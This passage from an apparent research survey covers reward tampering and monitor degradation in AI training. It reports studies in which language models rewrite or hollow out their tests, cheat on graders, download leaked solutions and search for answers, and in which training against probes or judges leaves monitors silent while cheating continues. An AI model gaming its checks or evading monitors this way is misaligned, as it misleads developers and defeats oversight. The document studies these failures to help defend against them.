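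Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result for several judges scoring the same answer. Each score is the answer's quality plus that judge's error. Suppose the scores are 78, 80 and 82. The quality may be 80, with errors of −2, 0 and 2, or it may be 50, with errors of 28, 30 and 32. The judges disagree by the same amount in both cases. For any set of answers, one can raise or lower each answer's quality and change every judge's error by the same amount in the opposite direction without changing the scores, provided the changes in quality average zero across the answers. One therefore cannot detect an error that all the judges share from the scores alone, without an outside measurement or a further assumption.

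The same ambiguity arises when a system learns from a demonstrator. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) notes that a perfect expert whose choices pass through a faulty channel can look exactly like a worse expert with a better channel. If 20% of the recorded choices seem random, we cannot tell from the record alone whether the expert or the channel is at fault.

### Seeing a state from somewhere else

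In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a robot's reward sensor fails in the shower, every reading it gets about showering comes from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues' solution is *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent can learn about one state's reward while it is in another. For instance, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful. Decoupled approval, a later training method, uses this idea against reward tampering.

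Their two-state example shows what the agent gains. Each state has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state gives corrupt readings. Each pair below lists the reward of state 1, then the reward of state 2.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

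With decoupled feedback, both states give the readings (0, 1). The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt, so the true rewards must be (0, 1). With ordinary feedback, each reward has a single reading, and either reading could be wrong. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both readings wrong.

By Theorem 19, the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if each state is visible either from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ states are corrupt. A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. Among $2q+1$ readings, at least $q+1$ are correct and therefore agree, so the majority value is correct. Under these conditions, the regret per step of the belief-based agent from Theorem 16 falls towards zero.

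When $q$ is 1, more than $2q$ means at least three vantage points, but the example had only two. Two were enough because they happened to agree, and if at most one view is corrupt, two matching views cannot both be wrong. If one view had given state 1 a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1, the agent would have known that one was corrupt but not which. A third view would have identified the correct one by matching it. In general, $q+1$ matching views are enough, but it takes $2q+1$ views to guarantee that $q+1$ of them will match.

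Repeated readings from the same place do not count as separate views. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers an attacker who corrupts only a minority of the readings of each reward. If the other readings are exact, the median of all the readings eventually gives the true value. But the sensor in the shower is wrong every time, so the median of its readings is wrong too.

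Everitt and colleagues also consider which kinds of feedback could meet the condition. Watching a person act often fails, because the person's actions mainly give information about states near the current one, where the agent may misread them. Stories can describe almost any state, and the agent can receive them in many places. People can carry out occasional careful evaluations in a laboratory that the designers have made safe.

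### Judges that make the same mistakes

The majority rule depends on the limit $q$, which an agent cannot confirm from the readings alone. Everitt and colleagues note that without such a limit, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. Raters who follow the same faulty guideline, models trained on the same data and tests copied from the same source can all fail together, so three such views may provide little more evidence than one.

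Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this in nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels for each item. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

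Better ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

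A large panel can also make a team too confident. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same formula to twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging cuts their random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The team cannot detect the remaining bias from low disagreement. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of language models that stand in for human users, attributes 58% of the variance in their errors to a component they all share. Adding the same error to every model does not change how much the models disagree.

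*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture, which is a reason to choose judges from different developers. It also found higher correlations between more accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairing models from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. This lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly.

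A single judge can give the same verdict across variations of a question and still be wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 60% of a set of 2,014 errors came from cases where the judge's answers were highly consistent.

Training against the judges did not cause the errors in most of these studies, so the studies are mainly evidence of shared bias, not corruption. They matter here because optimisation can exploit biases the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that averaging cancels errors that judges make separately, so selecting answers with high average scores favours the errors they share. Averaging still helped in a test on school mathematics problems, where choosing answers by the average score of five judges, rather than one judge's score, reduced the overstatement of quality and gave slightly better answers.

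### Failures that training metrics miss

Bajaj applies the distinction between structural and incidental blindness to four failures that can occur during training while the training loss, reward and benchmark scores all look healthy. The gauge reads too high in two of them, when a policy exploits its reward model and when the training data contain benchmark answers. In a third, the policy narrows to a small range of high-scoring answers. Each answer may deserve its score, but no score for a single answer can show the loss of variety.

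The fourth was a programming error in TRL, a widely used open-source library for this kind of training. The code applied a correction averaged over the whole answer instead of a separate one for each token, or piece of a word. According to Bajaj, the loss fell and the rewards rose as expected while the updates to the model were wrong. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with another project's published specification.

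Detecting each failure required something outside the standard metrics, such as human ratings, questions withheld from training, a measure of variety or a specification. Bajaj classes the TRL error as structural blindness, but also lists an audit of the token-level values as a way to find it. If the developers could have run that audit, their blindness was incidental rather than structural. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports similar cases in public rankings, where the results looked ordinary even though one grader had not run and another program had counted a cost twice.

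### Reference measurements

A team that wants to know whether its gauge has recovered therefore needs a *reference measurement*, a reading of the true goal that the optimised system could not have influenced. It has the same role as the safe state in Theorem 19. In the invented example, suppose experts who had no part in training put the system's true value at 60. The gauge reads 75, so its error is now 15. The team can subtract 15 from later readings while the gauge stays in the same state, but it needs a new reference after any training that might change that state. Fresh raters and checkpoint resets are attempts to obtain such a reference or to restore the gauge.

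A stronger judge is not automatically a reference. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single reference looks exactly like an error that all the other judges share. Adding a second reference solves this if the two references' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, because then only an error the judges share will appear in both comparisons. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge.

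Independence is hard to obtain outside tasks with checkable answers. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model ranked highly tended to rank low with the other. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, their statistical guarantee on the judges' shared error was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

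## Reward tampering: when the system changes how it is scored

A program either passes its tests or fails them, which gives programming tasks an exact check that open-ended tasks lack. That check is independent only if the system being tested cannot change it. Some coding agents work in the same file system as their tests, and an agent that edits the tests can earn full marks for a program that does not work.

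*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines *reward tampering* as an agent's inappropriate influence on its own reward process. That process includes the program that computes the reward, the sensors that supply its input and any route by which people update it. In the paper's running example, an agent earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. If the agent breaks a diamond into ten pieces and collects ten points, it has *gamed* a badly written reward, but the program still works as the designers wrote it. If the agent instead changes the program so that rocks count as diamonds, it has tampered, and the program will then give wrong scores even to an agent that does the task as intended.

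Gaming and tampering need different remedies. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a better reward can in principle end gaming, but to prevent tampering, designers may have to secure the software and hardware that compute the reward, as well as the feedback that trains it. The boundary between the two is not always clear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the reward and the limits of the environment together define the task, so if nobody has told an agent that the test file is off limits, editing it could count as either gaming or tampering.

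Some researchers define tampering as persistent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies language models that manipulate users into giving good ratings. It calls this "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what users want. The 2019 definition covers both momentary and permanent tampering.

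### How long the tampering lasts

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a simulated world that contains both kinds. An agent walks around a 3D room collecting apples, and its reward reaches it only through objects that it can move. The distance between two blocks stores the reward. To record a new value, the simulator places the *offset block* at that distance from where the *base block* originally stood. To read the value, the agent measures the distance between the blocks as they are now. In this invented sequence, the true reward is always 3:

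| Event | Base block | Offset block | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator records 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent pushes the offset block | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Simulator records 3 again | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent pushes the base block | −7 | 3 | 10 |
| Simulator records 3 again | −7 | 3 | 10 |

Moving the offset block corrupts only one reading, while moving the base block corrupts every reading until the episode ends and the simulator puts the objects back. Kumar and colleagues note that any process that optimises the observed reward favours large, lasting changes, though designers may also find these easier to prevent.

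Coding agents often start each attempt from a fresh copy of the files, so if an agent edits a test, the edit disappears when the attempt ends, unless later attempts inherit the files. But the false score the edit produced can remain in logs and datasets, and if the score was used in training, its effect can remain in the model's weights.

### Decoupled approval

One way to stop false scores from shaping the policy is to ensure that an act of tampering cannot raise its own score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a method based on the decoupled feedback described earlier. At each step of training:

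1. The agent, in state $s$, draws an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action $k$, the *query*, from the same policy.
3. A supervisor scores the query. This *approval*, $\delta(s,k)$, reflects how good $k$ would be in state $s$, including its long-term consequences.
4. The agent reads the score, which action $a$ may have corrupted.
5. Training changes the probability of $k$ according to that reading. It does not use the reading to judge $a$.

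Standard training uses the same action for both purposes, so an action that corrupts the reading gets the credit for the result. The update rule for decoupled approval is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, $\alpha$ the step size and $\tilde d$ the reading. The gradient is the direction that makes $k$ more likely, and a higher reading moves the policy further in that direction.

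The method's guarantee rests on an assumption about the corruption. Tampering must add the same amount to the score of every possible query:

$$\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}.$$

The added amount $c_{s'}$ depends on $s'$, the state that follows action $a$, but not on the query. Uesato and colleagues call this *additive query-independent corruption*. Their example is a button that increases the agent's score.

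Suppose the agent can collect an apple, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the reading. Its policy currently chooses each half the time. Under standard training, collecting the apple gives a reading of 1 and pressing the button gives 10, so the agent learns to press the button. Under decoupled approval, four combinations are equally likely:

| Action taken | Action queried | Reading |
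|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple | 1 |
| Apple | Button | 0 |
| Button | Apple | 11 |
| Button | Button | 10 |

The average reading is 6 for queries about the apple and 5 for queries about the button. The difference is 1, the same as without tampering, so the agent learns to collect the apple.

Uesato and colleagues' Proposition 7 proves this in general. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average update separates into two parts:

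$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]=\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the queries must add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely by the same total. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with accurate approval, but tampering still makes individual updates noisier.

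The result also covers lasting damage of this additive kind. If the agent has moved the base block, every query gets the same extra amount, which cancels as before. Training now pushes the policy in the right direction, but a team that uses the blocks to measure performance still gets a number that is too high.

### Results in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a room where small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading differed from the recorded value by more than 10 at any point. The control agent in the table learned from true rewards that bypassed the blocks, so it had no reason to move them.

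| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Control | 6% | 14.8 |

The control agent's 6% is the rate at which an agent disturbs the blocks by accident, and decoupled approval matched it. Most of the improvement over standard training came from using approval, with or without decoupling. The supervisor's score already covers long-term consequences, so the agent considers only its next score and gains nothing by walking across the room to reach the blocks. Without decoupling, the agent still tampered when its route to the apples passed the blocks. Uesato and colleagues expect decoupling to matter more when one action, such as a written instruction to another program, can set off a long series of smaller steps.

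A second version of the method, based on Q-learning (which estimates the value of each action), reduced tampering from 26% to 12% of episodes. Each result averages two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from a human supervisor, who would have to judge queried actions without seeing what they lead to.

The assumption about corruption also excludes important cases, such as a *self-aggrandising action*, which raises the score only for queries about itself. For example, an agent might rewrite its grader to give top marks to rewriting the grader. Queries about tampering then score highly just after tampering, and the extra amount no longer cancels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method could still work while the policy rarely chooses such actions, but they did not prove it.

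Tampering can also replace the score instead of adding to it. If the button in the example sets every reading to 10, the averages become 5.5 for the apple and 5 for the button. Training still favours the apple, but the difference is half what it should be. If the replacement is permanent, every reading is 10 from then on and the agent can learn nothing. Coding agents can do this kind of damage by changing a test so that it passes every program.

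### Coding models that rewrite their tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, permission to change the test code during training, without telling them to use it. The models solved programming puzzles and earned 0.5 points if their code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Training went through three phases:

- **Failed tampering (steps 0–10).** The models often rewrote the tests, but their new tests still contained real checks, which their own programs failed.
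- **Honest attempts (steps 10–25).** Rewriting had earned little, so the models turned to solving the puzzles. Most of the puzzles were too hard for them.
- **Successful tampering (from about step 25).** The models went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with code that checked nothing. This soon dominated training.

The pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model. A team that looked only at the middle phase could conclude that the problem had gone away, when the models had not yet found a version that worked.

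Wu and Tang traced the return of tampering to too little reward from honest solutions. When the puzzles were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering, but the weaker Llama model did return to it. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and tampering returned sooner when the limit was lower.

After training, Phi-4-mini tampered in 99.9% of its attempts when it could still change the tests. Without that permission, it solved 1.2% of new puzzles, while a copy trained without the loophole solved 15.2%. For Llama, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%. Removing the permission made the scores accurate again, but the policy had not recovered. The comparison does not show whether the models lost skills or never learned them. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the gap for Phi-4-mini was smaller, at 57.3% against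 68.2%, so its general ability to program had mostly survived.

Wu and Tang say that their set-up is a stress test and that developers can usually just deny access to the tests. This would protect later scores but would not correct false ones already in a dataset.

### False passes in stored data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed such scores from one model to another. Their task is an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can change both. Khalifa and colleagues also check each answer against the original problem, so they know which passes are false.

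The researchers collected 16,000 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) were false passes in which o4-mini had changed the problem or the test. Other models first learned to imitate these examples, then went through reinforcement learning with the test result as the reward.

Six of eight models did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning without the examples, but some of those six did after seeing them. Qwen2.5-7B almost never cheated at first, but by the end 96% of its answers were false passes. Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples and still almost never cheated.

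When Khalifa and colleagues removed the false passes and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero, even though the loophole was still open. The share of correct answers rose to about 78%, the highest of any remedy they tried. The filter worked because it compared each example with the original problem. The stored test results could not have identified the false passes, since every example in the dataset had passed.

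### Repairing environments during training

Large training runs use many *environments*, each a set of tasks with its own tools and grader, and developers may find an environment's faults only after a model has exploited them. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run, in which a 120-billion-parameter model learned to work as a team of agents across 147 environments. Every one to three days, the developers examined between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions. They looked for signs such as large groups of sessions with identical scores, and reconstructed the best-scoring work to see what the model had actually done. By the end, they had made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

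Most of the faults did not involve tampering. In 60 environments, the feedback revealed part of the reference answer, and in 16, a constant answer earned much of the available score. But some graders relied on files the agents could alter, and one test runner took its score from a file an agent could write to.

Blocking one exploit often led systems to find another. After the developers removed later versions of the code from one set of repair tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the solution from the internet instead. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated institutions that kept adding rules to close loopholes. Many of the new rules addressed an exploit's wording rather than its mechanism, so the models reworded the exploit and continued to use it.

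Zarov and colleagues also needed a way to detect tampering by agents that controlled almost everything inside their workspace. They used a server outside the workspace to compare the current list of files, and the times they last changed, with a list from the start of the session. They decided against verifying the checking tools with other tools from the same workspace, because an agent could have altered those too. The server makes tampering harder to hide, but it still depends on the workspace to produce the list, and an agent that replaced several tools in a coordinated way could falsify it. The developers had not seen this happen.

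*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler separation, in which the grader receives only the agent's proposed code change and tests it in a separate environment. Other changes to the agent's workspace do not carry over to that environment.

A repair can be faulty too. Some of Zarov and colleagues' new checks blocked honest work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) therefore accepts a new test as a repair only if a known correct solution passes and the targeted exploit fails. The audit runs both programs instead of relying on a model to judge the test. This method covers only exploits that someone has already found.

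Fixing a grader changes only the scores it gives from then on. Zarov and colleagues point out that training can discard a session that crashed, but if the environment returns a zero for it, the model learns from that zero as if it had failed the task. These false zeros are more likely after some kinds of behaviour than others, so they bias the policy instead of averaging out. To undo the effect of false scores on the weights, developers would have to return to a checkpoint from before the fault or find further training that reverses the effect.

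### Habits that outlast the loophole

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed. The answer depends on whether researchers count successful exploits or attempts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), stricter environments reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed about as many tasks as before. This is good evidence that closing loopholes protects the score, but weaker evidence that the models stopped looking for exploits, because they may have kept looking and found fewer.

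*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counted how often nine models tried to find leaked answers while working on 20 difficult repair tasks from large open-source projects. The environment had no internet access and no trace of the solutions, but nearly every model still searched for a leaked answer, mostly on the harder tasks. MiMo-V2.6 Flash did so even though, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its developers cleaned their environments, screened them for exploits and audited them throughout training. Claude Opus 4.8 did not search for leaked answers. Its only flagged action was to inspect installed software, which Gui considers normal work for that task.

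Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers, but the study includes no training experiment. The models could also have picked up the idea from ordinary text about benchmarks. In one session, the model's reasoning included a remark that benchmark designers usually copy a project's files and speculation that the solution might still be there.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) provides more direct evidence that loopholes in training create the habit. It tested two models on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. After reinforcement learning on tasks with deliberate loopholes, the models cheated in 52% and 13% of cases. After standard training on coding tasks, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%.

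A habit of cheating can also spread to tasks where the original exploit is useless. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval after training them on the arithmetic game. Among the solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated had risen from 4% to 41%. The models now mostly wrote programs that returned the answers to the visible tests, instead of changing the test code as they had in the game. Locking the test file would not have stopped this. Another language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

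Other habits depend on the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model about the loophole and how to use it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B exploited the loophole almost every time during training. When the researchers removed the instruction at test time, cheating nearly vanished, even though the loophole was still open. They conclude that the models had tied the behaviour to the prompt rather than adopting it generally. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) reports that an instruction to write original solutions also sharply reduced shortcuts in models with no such training, but adds that instructions cannot replace a secure environment.

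Inoculation leaves the ability to cheat in the weights, and a prompt can readily bring it out, as the near-100% cheating rate with the instruction present shows. Brief training on the old flawed tests was enough to bring it out in the coding model that Beigi and colleagues studied.

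## Detectors that stop working after training against them

Developers who can't close every loophole in a measure often add a detector that looks for cheating on it. The detector may be a language model that reads the system's answers or written reasoning, or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the system's internal activations. If people only look at the warnings, the detector doesn't affect what the system learns. But once warnings reduce the system's reward, training pushes the number of warnings down, which puts the detector under optimisation pressure too.

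After a system is trained against a detector, fewer warnings can mean less cheating or a worse detector. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest answers and flags about 3% of all answers. The system could be cheating 1% of the time, with the detector flagging 95% of the cheating answers (a *recall* of 95%). It could also be cheating half the time, with a recall of 4%.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found both situations in runs that differed only in their random seed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on programming tasks and penalised it using a monitor that estimates how early in its reasoning the model settles on an answer. They did three runs with each of two versions of the monitor, and the median suspicion score ended at zero in all six. In three of the runs, 9–16% of the programs passed the visible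 test but failed hidden ones, while in the other three 88–94% did. Each version of the monitor produced both outcomes, which only the hidden tests could distinguish.

Zhou and Tao also trained against a probe that had passed the same preliminary check as the other monitors. Its score was almost zero from the first recorded step, because the training code and the check read activations at different points in the text. All three runs against this probe ended in near-total cheating. Optimisation did not cause the fault, so it is not corruption, but the score would have reassured a team as much as one from a corrupted monitor.

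### Testing a detector on known cases

One way to check whether a detector still works is to test it on cases whose true labels are known. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four sets of such cases. It defines *measurement tampering* as a system manipulating several measurements at once to make a failed task look successful.

In the simplest set, short programs act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". When all three indicate a diamond, the case is a *real positive* if the diamond is still there and a *fake positive* if it is gone. A program could produce a fake positive by, for example, leaving a hard rock in the diamond's place and altering the other two measurements.

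Each set has two parts. The *trusted* examples are simple enough for people to understand, and their measurements always match the truth. In the *untrusted* examples, the measurements sometimes don't match the truth, and the detector never sees the true labels during training. Roger and colleagues use those labels to score the detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random real positive and a random fake one in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

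One of Roger and colleagues' methods trains a probe to recognise examples whose measurements disagree, in the hope that it will also detect tampering that has falsified every measurement. It and three other methods clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. Some methods also helped on invented business plans and on edited texts, but none beat the baselines at spotting incorrect programs that pass their tests. Roger and colleagues used fixed examples and note that they put no optimisation pressure on the detectors.

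### Two ways to train against a monitor

Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied that pressure in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, published in November 2026. They worked with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on programming problems whose test software had known flaws. The original model almost never exploited the flaws, but a version trained on these problems for 360 steps often did.

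Ustaomeroglu and Qu built their main monitor, RET, before any of this training. Another language model wrote examples of cheating and honest work, and RET learned to distinguish the two using the activations they produced in the original model. It gives each token a hacking score and flags a response if at least 20 of its tokens score above 0.7. They tested it on 553 responses from the version of the model that had learned to cheat. It flagged all 278 hacking responses and 14 of the 275 others, and ten of those 14 contained reasoning related to an exploit.

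They then trained the original model again for 720 steps, using monitors to discourage cheating in two ways. In *reward shaping*, tokens that the monitor flags earn less reward, and a heavily flagged response gets no credit for passing its tests. A *direct penalty* leaves the reward alone and adds the monitor's score to the loss, so training can adjust the weights in whatever direction lowers that score.

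An equation in Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, shows why the difference matters. Let $u$ be the monitor's score for an answer $\tau$ to a prompt $x$. In simplified form, the gradient of the average score is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[u]=\mathbb{E}\big[u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta u\big].$$

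Reward shaping trains only on the first term, which makes high-scoring answers rarer. The direct penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested trains only on the second, which lowers the score the same answer receives.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared six combinations of monitor and method with a control that had no monitor, and ran each with three seeds. Two of the monitors were simpler than RET: a linear probe, and a score based on the average difference between activations for cheating and honest text. To check the monitors afterwards, they fed the same 553 labelled responses through each trained model.

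| Training method and monitor | Runs in which hacking stayed low | Known hacking responses flagged at step 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping, RET | 3 of 3 | Nearly all |
| Reward shaping, linear probe | 3 of 3 | Nearly all |
| Direct penalty, RET | 0 of 3 | None |
| Direct penalty, RET with a linear output | 2 of 3 | None |
| Direct penalty, linear probe | 0 of 3 | None |
| Direct penalty, average difference | 0 of 3 | None |

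### A well-behaved model with a silent monitor

In the two successful direct-penalty runs, Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured the policy and the detector separately. They checked the policy's final code for known exploits using fixed rules, and by that measure the policy rarely cheated. They tested the detector on text that the policy had not written. The text and its labels were the same before and after training, so only a change in the detector could explain why it stopped raising alarms.

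In the third run with the same monitor, cheating returned. The monitor raised just as few alarms on the known cases in that run, so the developers could not have used the lack of alarms to tell whether cheating had returned. If a model from one of the two successful runs had later started cheating in the same ways, the monitor would probably have missed it. The damage is in the model's weights, so it remains when training stops. None of the runs continued without the penalty, so we don't know whether that would have reversed the damage.

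A few known cases are enough to reveal a failure this complete. A monitor with 90% recall would miss three independent cases in a row only once in a thousand tries, so even three straight misses would raise suspicion. If a monitor misses all of 278 independent cases, its recall on cases of that kind is below about 1.1% with 95% confidence. The result applies only to cases like those in the test. Ustaomeroglu and Qu note that their check covers supplied text, and that a trained model's own new responses may differ.

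A monitor that has stopped raising alarms may still contain useful information. After direct-penalty training, the standard version of RET still separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.992–0.993, but too few hacking tokens reached the old alarm threshold. A lower threshold might have restored the alarms. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest recalibrating or updating monitors during training, but did not test this.

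### Refitting the detector

Fel and colleagues tested whether a new detector could replace a damaged one. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine numbers to reach a target, which was also stored in a file the model was told not to open. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When they used a probe's score to discourage opening the file, the model almost stopped doing it.

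When training could act directly on the probe's score, the original probe's accuracy on known cases fell from 98% to 57% by update 150 (guessing would give 50%). The model had stopped opening the file, so this is another example of a model that behaves well while its detector is damaged. When the score affected only the reward, the original probe's accuracy was still 87–90%. A new probe fitted to the trained model's activations reached 97–98% in every case.

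In a second experiment, on harmful answers, lowering the threshold would not have been enough to restore the probe. After 400 updates with the direct method, the original probe for Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.30, which means it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Newly fitted probes reached 0.83–0.87, close to the original 0.87, so the activations still contained the information needed to distinguish the two. This experiment used a single seed.

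Refitting a probe requires labelled examples from a source other than the damaged probe. It also works less well if the network is then trained against each new probe. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly located an unwanted feature and removed it. When they did this at least every ten steps, a newly fitted linear probe could hardly detect the feature, though the network still used it and a more flexible probe could detect it.

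### Damage from reward penalties alone

In another November 2026 study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda found more damage from penalties that act only through the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose tests it could overwrite, with ten seeds for each condition. They lowered the reward when a probe or a judge model flagged an answer, but the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

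Wong and colleagues measured damage to the probe by comparing its scores for the same answers when processed by the trained model and by the original model. Training had lowered the scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe trained on examples of this exploit did suppress cheating in new runs, but its scores still fell by 0.32.

The two studies used different models, monitors and penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu counted alarms at a fixed threshold, while Wong and colleagues measured shifts in the score, which can occur without changing an alarm. No experiment isolates why their results differ. Fel and colleagues' probe also lost some accuracy under reward shaping, so reward shaping seems to do less damage in general than a direct penalty, but it can still do some.

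Wong and colleagues also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance during training. They simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, so that 70% or 90% remained correct. These simulated monitors performed at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for training to exploit.

Easing the pressure on a detector protects it but gives up some control over the policy. When the monitor had a larger share of the reward, fewer runs cheated and the probe's scores drifted more, though the link with drift was weak. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the probe did not drift, but some runs still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start.

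Replacing the detector with a similar one may not help either. In three runs that trained against the judge Qwen3 235B, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30–34% on the same runs.

Training can disturb a probe even when the probe is not a training target. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that routine fine-tuning often makes probes stale, usually because the signal has moved rather than disappeared. Developers have to test the probe again to detect this, but they can sometimes repair it without new labels by realigning the activations.

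### Retraining a model so that its reasoning is informative again

A detector that reads a model's written reasoning can become less accurate when training changes what the model writes, even if the detector itself stays fixed. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that such a monitor became less accurate on two of three tasks when the model was trained only for task success. Adding a reward based on the monitor lowered its accuracy on all three.

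Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to reverse this kind of damage by retraining the model. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained against a reasoning monitor. This model usually cheated on programming tests, and its reasoning rarely revealed the cheating.

The new training rewarded reasoning that helps to predict the model's output. For each prompt $x$, the model produces $n$ pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$. The reward for a pair is

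$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right],$$

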